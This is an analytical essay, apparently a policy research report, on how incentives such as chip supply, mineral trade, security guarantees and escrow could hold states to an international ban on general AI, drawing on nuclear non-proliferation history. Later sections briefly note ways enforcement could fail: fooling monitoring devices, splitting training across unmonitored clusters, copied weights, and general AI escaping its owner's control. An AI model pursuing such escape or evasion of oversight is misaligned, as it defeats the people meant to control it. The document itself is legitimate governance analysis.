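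The United States has refused chips more consistently than it has supplied them. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has let Nvidia sell China Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200. But in less than two years, Washington introduced and dropped a worldwide scheme, allowed sales of an older chip, and closed off much of the rental market. Chip supply must be consistent to work as an inducement. A ban on general AI would remove one reason for these reversals, since the United States would no longer be racing to build it, though it might still want to limit China's military.

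The rental market also makes it hard to deny chips to outsiders. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). A coalition would have to control cloud services as strictly as chip shipments in every member country.

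### Chinese minerals in return

China can also withhold minerals that chip makers need. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which most observers saw as retaliation for new American chip controls. It added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during the dispute over Trump's tariffs, and broadened them in October. After Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea later that month, China suspended the main measures for a year, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. It kept a ban on exports for American military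 use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

This was enforcement linkage by both sides. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying minerals. Retaliation seems to have helped bring this about, since The Straits Times credits China's export controls with pressing Washington to back down in 2025. This is evidence that two rivals can restrain each other by withholding supplies. But neither side had written the bargain down, and they disagreed about whether both were keeping it. American officials complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

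China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, saying it ran counter to what the leaders had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later China extended the suspension of its minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027.

Perhaps Beijing thought the punishment would do China more harm than good. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks China needs to stop the spiral of export controls and should hold off on adding new ones. This is the problem described earlier, that a punisher who considers only the future would rather keep trading. But the short extension preserves the threat for negotiations over the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. It is too early to tell whether China was unwilling to retaliate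 or was waiting for a better moment.

The next day, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, VOA reports. If the chip supply under an AI ban had been part of the same bargain, a dispute over manufacturing capacity could have interrupted it. A truce that the two governments extend by a couple of months at a time is also a poor basis for an agreement that has to last for decades.

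Both governments are trying to end their dependence on each other. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within 10 months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. That timeline is very optimistic, because the industry needs mines and refineries. If he succeeds, China will have less to withhold the next time Washington restricts chips.

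### Chips made at home

A recipient that can make its own chips has less to fear from a cut-off, even if its chips are worse than the imports. If the state in the earlier example could make the equivalent of 5,000 imported chips a year, its stock would settle at 25,000 after the cut-off instead of falling to zero. The state could also stockpile before a breakout by buying 40,000 chips a year for five years instead of 20,000. It would then start the breakout with 200,000 chips and have 600,000 chip-years to use. A coalition could prevent stockpiling by selling only replacements and collecting the old chips.

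Chan argues that American export controls slowed China's AI development in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41% in 2025. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 of its own. Chinese manufacturers also aim to increase advanced chip output fivefold within one or two years. Investors seem to agree with Chan, since shares in SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose as much as 9% when Washington announced the November rule.

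Denial may have done less than these figures suggest. Market share is a poor measure of progress when the strongest competitor can't sell its best products, and the plans for 2026 may not be met. China was also trying to build a chip industry long before the controls. It founded SMIC in 2000 and set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. Beijing kept most of the H200s out even when Washington was willing to sell them, so ending denial did not end the drive for self-sufficiency.

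China's substitutes for American chips are still far from adequate. Miller points out that Chinese companies rented a lot of computing power abroad, including through a reported $1.2 billion contract between Tencent and a data centre in Japan. They would have had less reason to do this if they could get enough good chips at home. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which wastes more chips and raises the cost of each one. Chan doesn't expect China's individual chips to match the best American ones for the foreseeable future. Chinese manufacturers instead connect large numbers of weaker chips, which works but uses more electricity.

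Export controls have probably sped up a chipmaking programme that China would have pursued anyway, though it still depends on foreign chips. A credible threat to cut off supply may have the same effect even if nobody carries it out, which is a bigger problem for a ban. Chips are a good inducement because the supplier can stop delivering them, but this also gives a cautious government a reason to make its own. Each new factory gives the coalition another place to inspect and makes it easier for the country to break out of the ban.

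Few countries could follow China in trying to build their own advanced chip industry. China has spent more than two decades on the effort and has a huge home market, yet it still can't make advanced chips in the volumes it wants, so a middling power would probably depend on foreign chips for at least as long. Chip supply is therefore a much better incentive for such countries than for China, provided that China is inside the ban. If China stayed out, its companies could sell chips to other states that had refused to join. Those chips would be worse than Nvidia's, but a government that wanted general AI might accept them, along with the cloud services that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are already expanding abroad.

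## Security guarantees and bargains over weapons programmes

Some of the governments that might buy inferior chips from a holdout would do so because they fear a rival, and a security guarantee offers them another way to be safe. Governments use that term for very different promises. A defence commitment obliges the guarantor to help if somebody attacks the recipient. The best known is Article 5 of the NATO treaty, though even that lets each member take "such action as it deems necessary". A promise not to attack is useful only if it comes from the state that the recipient fears. An assurance is weaker still, because the guarantor declares its support, or agrees to consult if trouble comes, without committing itself to any particular action.

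A defence commitment can replace a weapon because both deter attack. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that a state is willing to build nuclear weapons only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers. It also needs the opportunity, which depends on its power relative to its opponents. A guarantee reduces a state's willingness to build weapons but not its ability, so a state that loses its guarantor can still decide to build them.

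### Whether alliances restrain nuclear programmes

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. Bleek and Lorber concluded that guarantees make recipients significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Dan Reiter, in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), got less encouraging results when he tested three forms of protection separately. He found strong evidence that placing a guarantor's nuclear weapons on an ally's soil reduces the ally's motive to build its own. He found very limited evidence that alliances have this effect, and no evidence that foreign troops do. He adds that a threatened state may refuse some kinds of protection because, for example, hosting a guarantor's nuclear weapons could draw it into a war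 it wanted to avoid.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, writing for the London School of Economics website in 2014, found that having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best ways to deter attacks, but that stationing nuclear weapons in the protected country made a negligible difference. This doesn't contradict Reiter, because an enemy may take a public treaty seriously while the protected country remains nervous and wants to see the weapons.

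None of these studies could assign guarantees at random. The United States tends to protect states that face serious threats, and those states have the strongest reasons to want a bomb, which would make guarantees look less effective than they are. The United States may also decline to protect governments it expects to build a bomb anyway, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are.

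### Protection as leverage

Many states under American protection have still explored nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that this is because a threatened state can never be sure its protector will stay, so reassurance alone doesn't stop it from wanting a bomb. The protector also has to threaten to abandon the ally if it builds one, and promise to keep protecting it if it doesn't.

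Gerzhoy's main case is West Germany from 1954 to 1969. It had a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil, and American nuclear weapons that its own soldiers could physically access. Its leaders were still interested in a national arsenal, and Gerzhoy argues that they gave up the idea because the United States combined threats with assurances. By his count, 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

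Nicholas Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the argument convincing but asks why allies didn't see the threats coming. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for punishing nuclear programmes until the 1970s, so West Germany may not have expected pressure. He also asks how much reassurance is enough, since West German interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Johnson dropped plans for a jointly run NATO nuclear force, even though US troops stayed. Domestic politics probably mattered too, since West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969, weeks after a change of government.

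Gerzhoy's argument fits the compliance condition. Suppose protection is worth $20 billion a year to an ally that thinks it has a 90% chance of being defended as long as it has no weapons programme. If starting one would cut that chance to 80%, the ally would lose $2 billion a year in expected protection. If it would cut the chance to 20%, the ally would lose $14 billion. An unconditional guarantee makes the ally safer, but the ally wouldn't lose it by cheating. A guarantor also has no leverage if everyone expects it to leave.

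A protector's threat to leave might also increase the fear that makes a country want a bomb. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts from 16 European NATO countries rated their support for a national nuclear weapon on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.18 when they imagined an American president refusing to defend their country unless it spent more on defence, and to 2.35 when they imagined him abandoning it or withdrawing his troops unconditionally. This suggests that a conditional threat increases support for a bomb less than an unconditional withdrawal does, though the survey is only indirect evidence about threats over weapons programmes because its condition concerned spending.

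### South Korea

The United States had more than 50,000 troops in South Korea in the 1960s, along with tactical nuclear weapons. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about a third of the troops and barely consulted Seoul. South Korea began studying nuclear weapons that year, and two years later President Park Chung Hee's government started funding a programme. The number of American nuclear weapons in the country stayed about the same, which fits poorly with Reiter's finding. A sudden withdrawal may frighten an ally more than a low but steady number of troops, and a comparison of troop levels might not show this.

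Baillie (2018), who studied South Korea from 1969 to 1981, argues that allies judge a guarantee by the guarantor's capability, interests and resolve. The United States could still have destroyed North Korea after 1970, but President Park had new reason to doubt whether it would want to.

When Washington discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme, it used the whole relationship between the two countries as leverage, including the loans and technology that South Korea's power reactors needed. Seoul ratified the NPT in 1975 and soon dropped its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. In 1977 President Carter set out to withdraw all American ground troops. Suspicions of a weapons programme returned, and South Korean scientists carried out undeclared plutonium research in the early 1980s. Fifty years later, South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so the combination of American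 protection and pressure worked, though it did not end the country's interest in them.

Park doesn't seem to have gained much by alarming the United States, his protector. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (2025) draws on declassified American embassy cables and concludes that his nuclear moves made US policymakers see him as an unpredictable and even dangerous client.

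The debate has returned because North Korea now has nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, so an American president who defended Seoul might put American cities at risk. In polls in the 2020s, around 70% of South Koreans have favoured their country having its own nuclear weapons. In April 2023 Washington gave South Korea a larger role in consultations on nuclear planning, and Seoul reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

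Some commentators now want the United States to accept friendly countries having nuclear weapons. Dalton (2026) calls this "friendly proliferation" and criticises its advocates for rarely thinking through the consequences. He connects the idea to alliances becoming more transactional on both sides. A guarantor that openly treats protection as a short-term deal will find it hard to get other countries to forgo nuclear weapons for decades in return.

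In the 1970s, Japanese critics of the NPT objected to giving up nuclear weapons for the treaty's initial 25 years when the United States could end its alliance with Japan at one year's notice. Japan's foreign minister obtained new American assurances in Washington in April 1975, and parliament approved the treaty a year later. An indefinite ban on general AI would widen this mismatch between the length of the commitment and that of the guarantee.

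### Four bargains

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium plants. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors by a target date of 2003, supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished, and move towards normal relations. It also agreed to give a formal assurance that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against the North.

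North Korea kept its plutonium plants frozen under inspection for eight years. Most of the oil arrived, though often late. An international consortium didn't pour the first reactor's concrete until August 2002, and the United States had eased few sanctions before 2000. By then North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. American officials confronted it in October 2002, and the consortium stopped the oil shortly afterwards. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

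Ukraine made its bargain in Budapest in December 1994. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine promised to give them up and join the NPT. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They also undertook to consult, and to go to the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, but they did not promise to defend it.

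Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996 and received reactor fuel and American money for dismantling missiles. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons, which the memorandum did not require them to do, but no troops. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* suggests that NATO membership might have deterred the attack.

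According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, about 30% of Ukrainians wanted to keep nuclear weapons in 1994, and 73% supported restoring them in December 2024. Ukraine has signed 28 bilateral security agreements, but officials describe them as supplements to NATO membership, not substitutes for it.

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with Britain and the United States. They offered to end Libya's isolation through trade and diplomatic relations, but he received no defence commitment. Libya handed over its centrifuges and a bomb design within months, though it secretly kept some chemical weapons. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

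In March 2011 Western air forces began bombing Gaddafi's troops during an uprising, under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. No one had promised Gaddafi protection, but the intervention persuaded others that disarming was dangerous. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick that had left the country open to invasion.

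Iran, already an NPT member, reached its agreement with six powers in July 2015. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, to keep at most 300 kilograms of it and to accept closer inspection. In return, the six powers promised to lift sanctions. Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. The main sanctions ended in January 2016, but the United States kept some for other reasons, and these still deterred many foreign banks. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019.

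### Failures by suppliers and by recipients

Ukraine's bargain failed because one supplier attacked the recipient, and Iran's because one supplier left while the recipient was complying. Both sides were at fault in North Korea's. The suppliers were years late with the reactors, but that doesn't explain why North Korea was secretly enriching uranium while it still collected the oil. In Libya the suppliers largely delivered what they had promised and the recipient largely disarmed, but the promise left out what Gaddafi most needed.

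The recipients also differed in how easily they could reverse their concessions. Ukraine could not get its warheads back, and Libya had shipped its equipment abroad. North Korea still had its reactor and spent fuel, and Iran still had centrifuges and the people who knew how to run them. Both could rebuild their programmes when the bargain collapsed, which made them more dangerous but also gave their partners a reason to keep their promises. A state that surrenders its chips in the first month of an AI ban would, like Ukraine, be unable to get them back if the promised protection never came.

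The Iran nuclear deal protected the countries offering sanctions relief much better than it protected Iran. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes how any participant could notify the Security Council that another was not meeting its commitments. UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Britain and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. The United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving the deal in 2018. Iran's only remedy was to stop complying, which exposed it to more sanctions.

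Four famous cases can't show how often such bargains fail, because they became famous largely by failing. Kazakhstan and Belarus signed memoranda like Ukraine's on the same day and also gave up their Soviet warheads. Russia has invaded neither, and few people cite them. In Gerzhoy's count, 15 of the 27 states under American protection never explored nuclear weapons. Some of them might have explored them without protection, while others would never have wanted a bomb, and outsiders can't tell which states belong to which group.

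A bargain can limit a weapons programme even if it later collapses. When North Korea froze its programme in 1994, it was building two larger reactors that could eventually have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and it never finished them. An eight-year pause under an AI ban might be as valuable if it gave alignment research time to progress, but it would achieve little if the state then needed only months to catch up.

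### What a guarantor could promise under an AI ban

No state has yet offered a security guarantee in return for staying out of general AI. The most obvious guarantee would be a promise to try to stop any state that breaks the ban, by sabotage or force if necessary. In one respect this is more believable than a promise to defend Seoul, because a guarantor that feared general AI would also be protecting itself. For the same reason, it is a poor inducement. Stopping a breakout protects outsiders as much as members, and the guarantor could hardly let a dangerous project continue because a neighbouring country had refused to sign. In the participation condition, such protection adds to both $S$ and $S'$.

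A coalition could promise to defend members against ordinary attacks, such as an invasion or a campaign of cyberattacks, on condition that they keep to the ban, because a guarantor can withhold this kind of help. The offer would suit a middling power with a hostile neighbour. It would also carry the risk Reiter describes, that a member might be drawn into a war between its guarantor and another great power. States that already have American protection would gain little from the offer unless Washington was prepared to end that protection.

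Neither the United States nor China would rely on a third state for its defence, and no other state could force either of them to stop a national AI project without risking nuclear war. Each could instead offer the other restraint, along with enough access for inspectors to confirm that it was keeping its word.

Members could also share defensive tools. A tool AI that finds weaknesses in software would help a small country fix those in its hospitals and power stations before an attacker exploited them, but it could also find weaknesses in someone else's systems. Suppliers could reduce that danger by running the tool themselves and letting each country scan only systems that it had proved were its own. Patell and Guest discuss a similar restriction in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they describe "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Recognising aggression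 is hard, and both the owner and its enemies would have reasons to deceive the system. A rule that limits scans to a country's own systems is much easier to build and check.

### Making a promise of restraint believable

A state in a ban may still fear a member that is far ahead. The leader could use its tool AI for cyberattacks or new weapons, and it could probably break out of the ban faster than anyone else. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use an AI advantage to threaten their survival. They consider a country that does build very powerful AI. Such a country would find it harder to reassure others than a country inside a ban would, but much of their reasoning applies to both.

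Their model has two states. The first may be restrained or aggressive, and the second can't tell which. The first state sends a costly signal of restraint. The second then decides whether to attack, which would cost each state $c$. If it waits, the first state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive state would gain $V$ by using it.

The first state can't prove its restraint with money that it spends up front and loses whatever it does later. A restrained state would spend up to $c$, its loss from war, to avoid the attack. An aggressive state would spend up to $c + V$, because it also wants the chance to dominate, which it values at $V$. If $c$ is 10 and $V$ is 50, the restrained state would spend up to 10 and the aggressive state up to 60, so the aggressive state could match anything the restrained one would spend.

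A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise can work. If the penalty is at least $V$, even an aggressive state does better to hold back, and the other side no longer needs to know its intentions. But a penalty that large is hard to find. Loss of reputation is a weak penalty, since voters might forgive a leader who broke a promise to an enemy and won. Patell and Guest also point out that a sum that looks huge today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made rich. Governments also change, so one president's sincere promise is little evidence of what the next will do.

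Under a ban, today's penalties keep more of their force because $V$ comes only from better tools as long as nobody builds general AI. A successful breakout would remove that advantage.

The most concrete penalty they propose is escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. They suggest using AI chips. The United States could place a large number of them in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

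This would fit a ban fairly well, because a state that broke the ban would lose computing power just when it wanted more. But the United States and China could not just hold each other's chips. Suppose each owns a million chips and keeps 400,000 of them in the other's territory. A state that broke the ban would lose its 400,000 abroad but could seize the other's 400,000 on its own territory, so it would still have a million. The chips would have to be in a third country or have locks that the host couldn't open. A third country would need its own inspectors, and Patell and Guest concede that a very powerful state might take the chips back by force.

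Patell and Guest also suggest automatic degradation, in which a first strike by the state that made the promise would trigger a lock on some of its own key assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. Both sides would have to trust the trigger. A false alarm could lock the assets of a country that had done nothing wrong, and an enemy might try to cause one. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept anything so intrusive today.

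More ordinary measures include strengthening congressional control over the use of force and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Each is weak evidence of restraint, but they may still be enough to prevent an attack, because the other side is also uncertain about the danger. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival dominated it and 20 by attacking first, so that it attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 20%. If it is sure that the rival will get a decisive advantage, it attacks unless it thinks the rival is at least 80% likely to show restraint. If it sees only a 35% chance that the rival will get such an advantage, it holds back even if it thinks restraint is only 50% likely, because the chance of domination is then 17.5%.

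### If another state's breakout succeeds

A guarantee against breakout is valuable mainly before the breakout succeeds. Suppose a state sees a 10% chance that a rival will build general AI, and would lose 100 units if that happened. Its expected loss is 10. A programme of its own would halve that loss, so the programme is worth 5. If its expense and the penalties for breaking the ban total 3, the state builds.

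If a guarantor could stop 60% of such attempts and was certain to act, the chance of a successful breakout would fall to 4%. The state's own programme would then be worth only 2, and it would do better to refrain. If the state thought there was only an even chance that the guarantor would act, the chance of a successful breakout would be 7%, its programme would be worth 3.5 and it would build. With these invented numbers, the state needs to be at least two-thirds confident that its guarantor would act.

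The value of a security guarantee after a successful breakout depends on how much power general AI confers. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether AI could give any state a decisive advantage, because the state would also have to prevent unacceptable retaliation. If the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons against a country that had general AI, its promise to defend an ally would keep some of its value. But allies would have more reason than South Korea to doubt that an American president would accept the risk of defending them.

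If general AI made its owner unbeatable, or escaped its owner's control, the guarantor could protect neither its allies nor itself. A state that expected either outcome would judge a guarantee only by whether the guarantor could stop a violator of the ban before it built general AI.

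## How inducements decay

A guarantor that could stop a violator today may have too little time to do so in ten years, when better chips and methods would let the violator build general AI sooner. Other inducements can decay too, and slack then falls because a member has either less to lose or more to gain by cheating.

The decay of an inducement is harder to notice than a broken promise. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, everyone knew the same day. But when an inducement gradually loses its value to one member, the others may find out only when that member leaves.

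### Causes and signs

Five causes seem likely to matter for a ban on general AI, and each should leave a trace that a coalition could look for.

| Cause | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes appear | Losing the benefit hurts less | The member gets a growing share of its supply from outside the coalition |
| The member absorbs the benefit | The supplier can't take it back | The member runs and repairs what it received without the supplier's help |
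| Suppliers lose interest | The member expects to lose the benefit anyway | Deliveries and payments fall behind what suppliers promised |
| The benefit builds the member's capacity | Breakout gets easier | The member would need less time to build general AI after expelling inspectors |
| Chips and algorithms improve | The temptation grows | Permitted models reach the same test score with less computation |

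A country that controls an input loses most of its leverage while substitutes still have a small market share. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that a country controlling 95% of an input has far more leverage than one controlling 85%. An alternative supplier with even a tenth of the market lets a medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure.

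A standard formula for substitution gives a sense of why. If a supplier provides a share $h$ of an input and then cuts a buyer off, the cost of the input rises by a factor of

$$(1-h)^{-1/(e-1)},$$

where $e$ measures how easily buyers can switch. With an $e$ of 3, losing a supplier with 99% of the market multiplies the cost by 10. Losing one with 90% multiplies it by 3.2, and losing one with 80% by 2.2. Most of the supplier's leverage has gone by the time the alternative reaches 10%.

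Russia began building up its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones after 2014. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect, though Russia's oil income probably contributed too. Using language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, they also found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by doing more research of their own. A coalition should therefore start worrying about a member's alternatives long before they could replace everything it supplies. A tenth of the world market would be a much weaker safeguard for a country as large as China.

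The best-known account of an absorbed benefit is the "obsolescing bargain", which the economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971. A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine offers it generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine and trained local engineers, it can't move the mine, so the government can raise the company's taxes or seize the mine. A coalition that builds a data centre in a member state is in the same position as the company.

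Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American firms in 49 countries to test whether the same thing happens to factories. He found no general tendency. Host governments could become the stronger party when the technology was mature and the industry was not very integrated across borders. Where technology kept changing and global integration was spreading, bargaining power shifted very slowly, and the company's power could even grow. Kobrin adds that oil companies regained some bargaining power when they had to drill in deep water, which took more advanced technology. His study compares subsidiaries across countries and industries, so its conclusions about change over time are partly inferred.

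A ban would push general AI towards becoming a mature technology, which recipients can learn to run without help, so its suppliers would tend to lose bargaining power. Suppliers of narrow tools that keep changing would probably keep theirs for longer.

Suppliers may lose interest because the ban is working. If nobody builds general AI and nothing terrible happens, voters may start to see the payments as money spent on an imaginary danger. Recipients' views can change too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states to revise their assessments of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other policy areas. A government that stops believing in the danger has more to gain from cheating, even if the technology has not changed.

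The technology will probably change. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The computation needed would fall to a hundredth in a little over four years at the lower rate, which is the one Scher and colleagues cite, and in under 14 months at the higher rate. Both estimates come from a period of open research, and a ban that restricted research should slow the trend.

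### What decay does to the linked example

In the earlier example, a member that broke the linked treaty would gain 43 at once and lose 54 in present value. Half of that loss was trade, which was assumed to be worth 3 a year forever. If members expect that trade to shrink, they have less to lose even before it does.

Suppose the yearly value at stake in trade shrinks by a fraction $r$ each year, while the gain from cheating on AI grows by a fraction $u$. After $t$ years, the treaty still holds if

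$$27 + 3\,\frac{x}{1-x}\,(1-r)^t \;\ge\; 40\,(1+u)^t + 3, \qquad x = 0.9\,(1-r).$$

The left side is the loss from cheating, valued in that year, and the right side is the gain. The last 3 is the one-time gain from cheating on trade, which stays constant here for simplicity.

| What changes each year | Loss at the start | Gain at the start | When the treaty fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade at stake shrinks by 10% | 39.8 | 43 | At once |
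| Trade at stake shrinks by 5% | 44.7 | 43 | Third year |
| Gain from cheating on AI grows by 5% | 54 | 43 | Sixth year |
| Trade shrinks by 5% and the AI gain grows by 5% | 44.7 | 43 | Second year |

If members expect the trade at stake to shrink by 10% a year, losing it costs 12.8 in present value instead of 27, and the ban fails before trade has fallen at all. At 5% a year, the total loss starts at 44.7, falls to 43.8 after a year, and then drops just below 43. Members who can foresee the year the treaty will fail have a reason to cheat before then, because they have fewer years of cooperation left to lose. Finke sees a related problem with treaties that have a known expiry date, since AI developers could spend the last years preparing to expand.

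Work on cartels supports the idea that an inducement's expected future value matters as well as its current value. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) found that firms have the most trouble colluding during recessions, when a price war would cost them relatively little in future profits. In the paper's model, prices at a given level of demand are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. Similarly, two states with the same trade at stake today could behave differently if one expected that trade to grow and the other expected it to shrink.

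*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) argues that firms are often more tempted to undercut a cartel when demand is high, so the cartel does best to accept lower profits at those times. An AI coalition could similarly allow larger training runs as the temptation to cheat grew. Members would then gain less by cheating, but everyone would move closer to general AI.

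Some benefits may end suddenly rather than shrink. Suppose trade stays worth 3 a year, but members see a 5% chance each year that their partner will end it even if they comply. The loss from cheating is then 44.7, as with 5% shrinkage, but it stays at that level while the trade lasts. The treaty holds unless members put the yearly chance above about 6%. A supplier that is slowly losing interest can therefore look reliable for years, and then one more late delivery might raise members' estimate above that threshold.

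### Gan's pause and the time left to respond

In Gan's model of a pause, members lose the ability to deter cheating even though neither country's AI has improved. As computing power grows, the leader has less time to discover a breach by the laggard and respond.

A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does, the two race and it gets 1, compared with 2.5 from the pause before inspection costs. A country therefore does better to comply if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%. Inspectors who would find a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ times a month, and have $w$ months to do so, succeed with probability $1 - e^{-mw}$. Reaching 32% takes

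$$m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Inspections at that rate cost each country $27m$. A country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will accept these inspections only if $m$ is at most about 0.056. Both requirements can hold only if $w$ is at least 6.9 months. The laggard would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 6.9 after 18.9 months of compliance. After that, the necessary inspections cost more than a country gains from the pause.

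| Version of the model | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The rivals are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
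| The rivals are equal and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan assumes it reduces the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. With inspections at half the cost, month 31.8 is the latest a breakout could begin and still succeed before the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, not the point at which cooperation fails.

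These dates are not forecasts, because Gan assumed the payoffs, the cost of inspections, the growth of computing power, the laggard's six-month lag and the length of the pause. He also fixed the time for answering a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that time shrank as computing power grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress gave the leader a decisive advantage, the last month would be 12.4 instead of 18.9. He calculates the payoffs from the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and acknowledges that no evidence guides those values.

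A bigger doubt is whether temporarily overtaking the leader counts as a successful breakout. In Gan's simulation, a laggard that advanced secretly from the first day would overtake a leader that waited the full 36 months, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. Gan's dates matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. That may be more plausible for a ban with no end date, because the leader would have no scheduled restart to rely on.

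A coalition has another reason to be careful about using chips as an inducement. In the model, the response time would fall towards zero if computing power grew without limit during a ban. Selling members only replacement chips would slow that growth, but chips better than the ones they replaced would still add some computing power.

### Losing the ability to enforce a ban

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. He describes 15 developments that could make this harder, and judges five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. He is mainly concerned with the period before a ban, but many of these developments could also undermine one already in force.

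Smuggling and ordinary sales could scatter chips too widely for governments to find them, and chip factories could spread to more countries. Members might also learn to fool the monitoring devices. Training limits could become less effective too. Better methods could let a developer spread one large run across many small, unmonitored clusters, and continued progress in algorithms could eventually make a single consumer chip enough to train a dangerous model.

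The hardest developments to undo involve a dangerous model that already exists. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but it could run on a few, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters. Developers also make many copies of a model during training. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. According to Barnett, nobody knows how to prove to other states that every copy is gone.

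Larger inducements can make up for some kinds of decay. If a coalition's trade became less valuable to a member, for example, the coalition could offer more of it. Larger inducements would not make up for the leak of a model able to automate AI research. A member could continue development from that model with little risk that inspectors would notice, and the threat of losing a benefit does little to deter a member when detection is unlikely.

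The reversibility ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and his institute favours a halt, so it has a reason to stress urgency. The claim about copied models is strong because it follows from how computers store data. His claim that chips are becoming too scattered is less certain. He acknowledges that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, though the number of chips elsewhere is growing fast.

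Barnett also says that none of these developments has a clear point of no return, which limits what a coalition could learn from the signs of decay listed earlier. It might see that a member's breakout time had fallen from two years to one without knowing whether one year was enough. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable for cheap measures such as tracking chips, but uncertainty about the point of no return is a weaker argument for expensive ones.

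### When benefits hold members more tightly

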